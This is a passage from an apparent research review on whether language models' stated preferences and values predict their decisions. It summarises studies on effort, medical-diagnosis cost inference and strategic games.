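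On this account, a model's values could still guide decisions that its training leaves open. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict what they advised about donations and which requests they refused. The effects on task performance were mixed or absent. This is roughly what we would expect if training makes a model put similar effort into every task but still lets its preferences affect its judgments.

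Together, the two studies are a reason to be cautious about Zhou and Ackerman's suggestion that preferences which seem misaligned may not be a safety concern. An adviser who favors some nationalities over others can do harm without working any harder for the ones they favor. But if defenders of the ranking can use training to explain away every case in which it fails to affect behavior, then the ranking predicts nothing. Someone who attributes values to a model should say in advance which decisions those values will affect.

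Researchers could check the reply by letting a model choose between two equally difficult tasks that lead to different outcomes. Training a model to do every task well gives it no reason to pick one over the other. They could also repeat the incentive experiment on a model before and after post-training. If preference is linked to effort before post-training but not after, training removed the link.

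### Costs implied by decisions

A researcher can infer a model's preferences from its decisions instead of asking what it prefers. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this with medical diagnoses. They gave four model configurations descriptions of patients who might have heart disease, diabetes or one of two childhood conditions. For each patient, the model could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer the decision. In a separate conversation, it estimated the probability p that the patient had the illness.

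A false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral each have a cost. The expected costs of the three actions are

- diagnosing the illness: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm,
- ruling it out: p × cost of a missed illness,
- deferring: cost of a deferral.

If the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring, a consistent model rules the illness out when it puts the probability of illness below 12.5%, diagnoses it above 50%, and defers in between. Yamin and colleagues started from each model's decisions and found the penalties that best explained them. They then counted how often the model chose the option with the lowest expected penalty, given those fitted penalties and its own probabilities. For comparison, they repeated the count using the penalties the models stated when asked.

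| Model | Stated costs | Inferred costs | Inferred costs, own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The decisions are fairly consistent with some set of costs, but not with the costs the models state. But a good score does not always mean a model weighed the risks, because in some conditions the models deferred almost every time, and a very low cost of deferral fits that behavior perfectly.

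The last column contains the most important result for anyone hoping to infer stable values. Yamin and colleagues put the model's own estimate of p into the prompt, which added no information because the model had already made that estimate from the same evidence. The decisions became more consistent, but the implied costs changed. The models deferred less, as if deferral had a higher cost. GPT-5 with high reasoning was perfectly consistent under this prompt but had different priorities under another prompt.

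The inferred costs predict behavior well only while the prompt stays much the same. Yamin and colleagues used each model's original costs to predict how much its decisions would improve when they gave it the correct probabilities. The correlation between predicted and actual improvement was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 when they inferred the costs again from the new decisions, but those were the decisions they wanted to predict. When they told a model which costs to use, the costs implied by its decisions usually moved in the right direction, but they often moved too little or too far, and sometimes they moved the wrong way.

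*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* compares standard preference questionnaires with strategic games. In the questionnaires, every model gave great weight to the environment. The same models' moves in games implied much less weight on the environment and much less concern for the other player's payoff. One would expect this gap from models that answer questionnaires the way a considerate person would. But a game also requires a player to anticipate what others will do, and a model that does this badly may look more selfish than it is.
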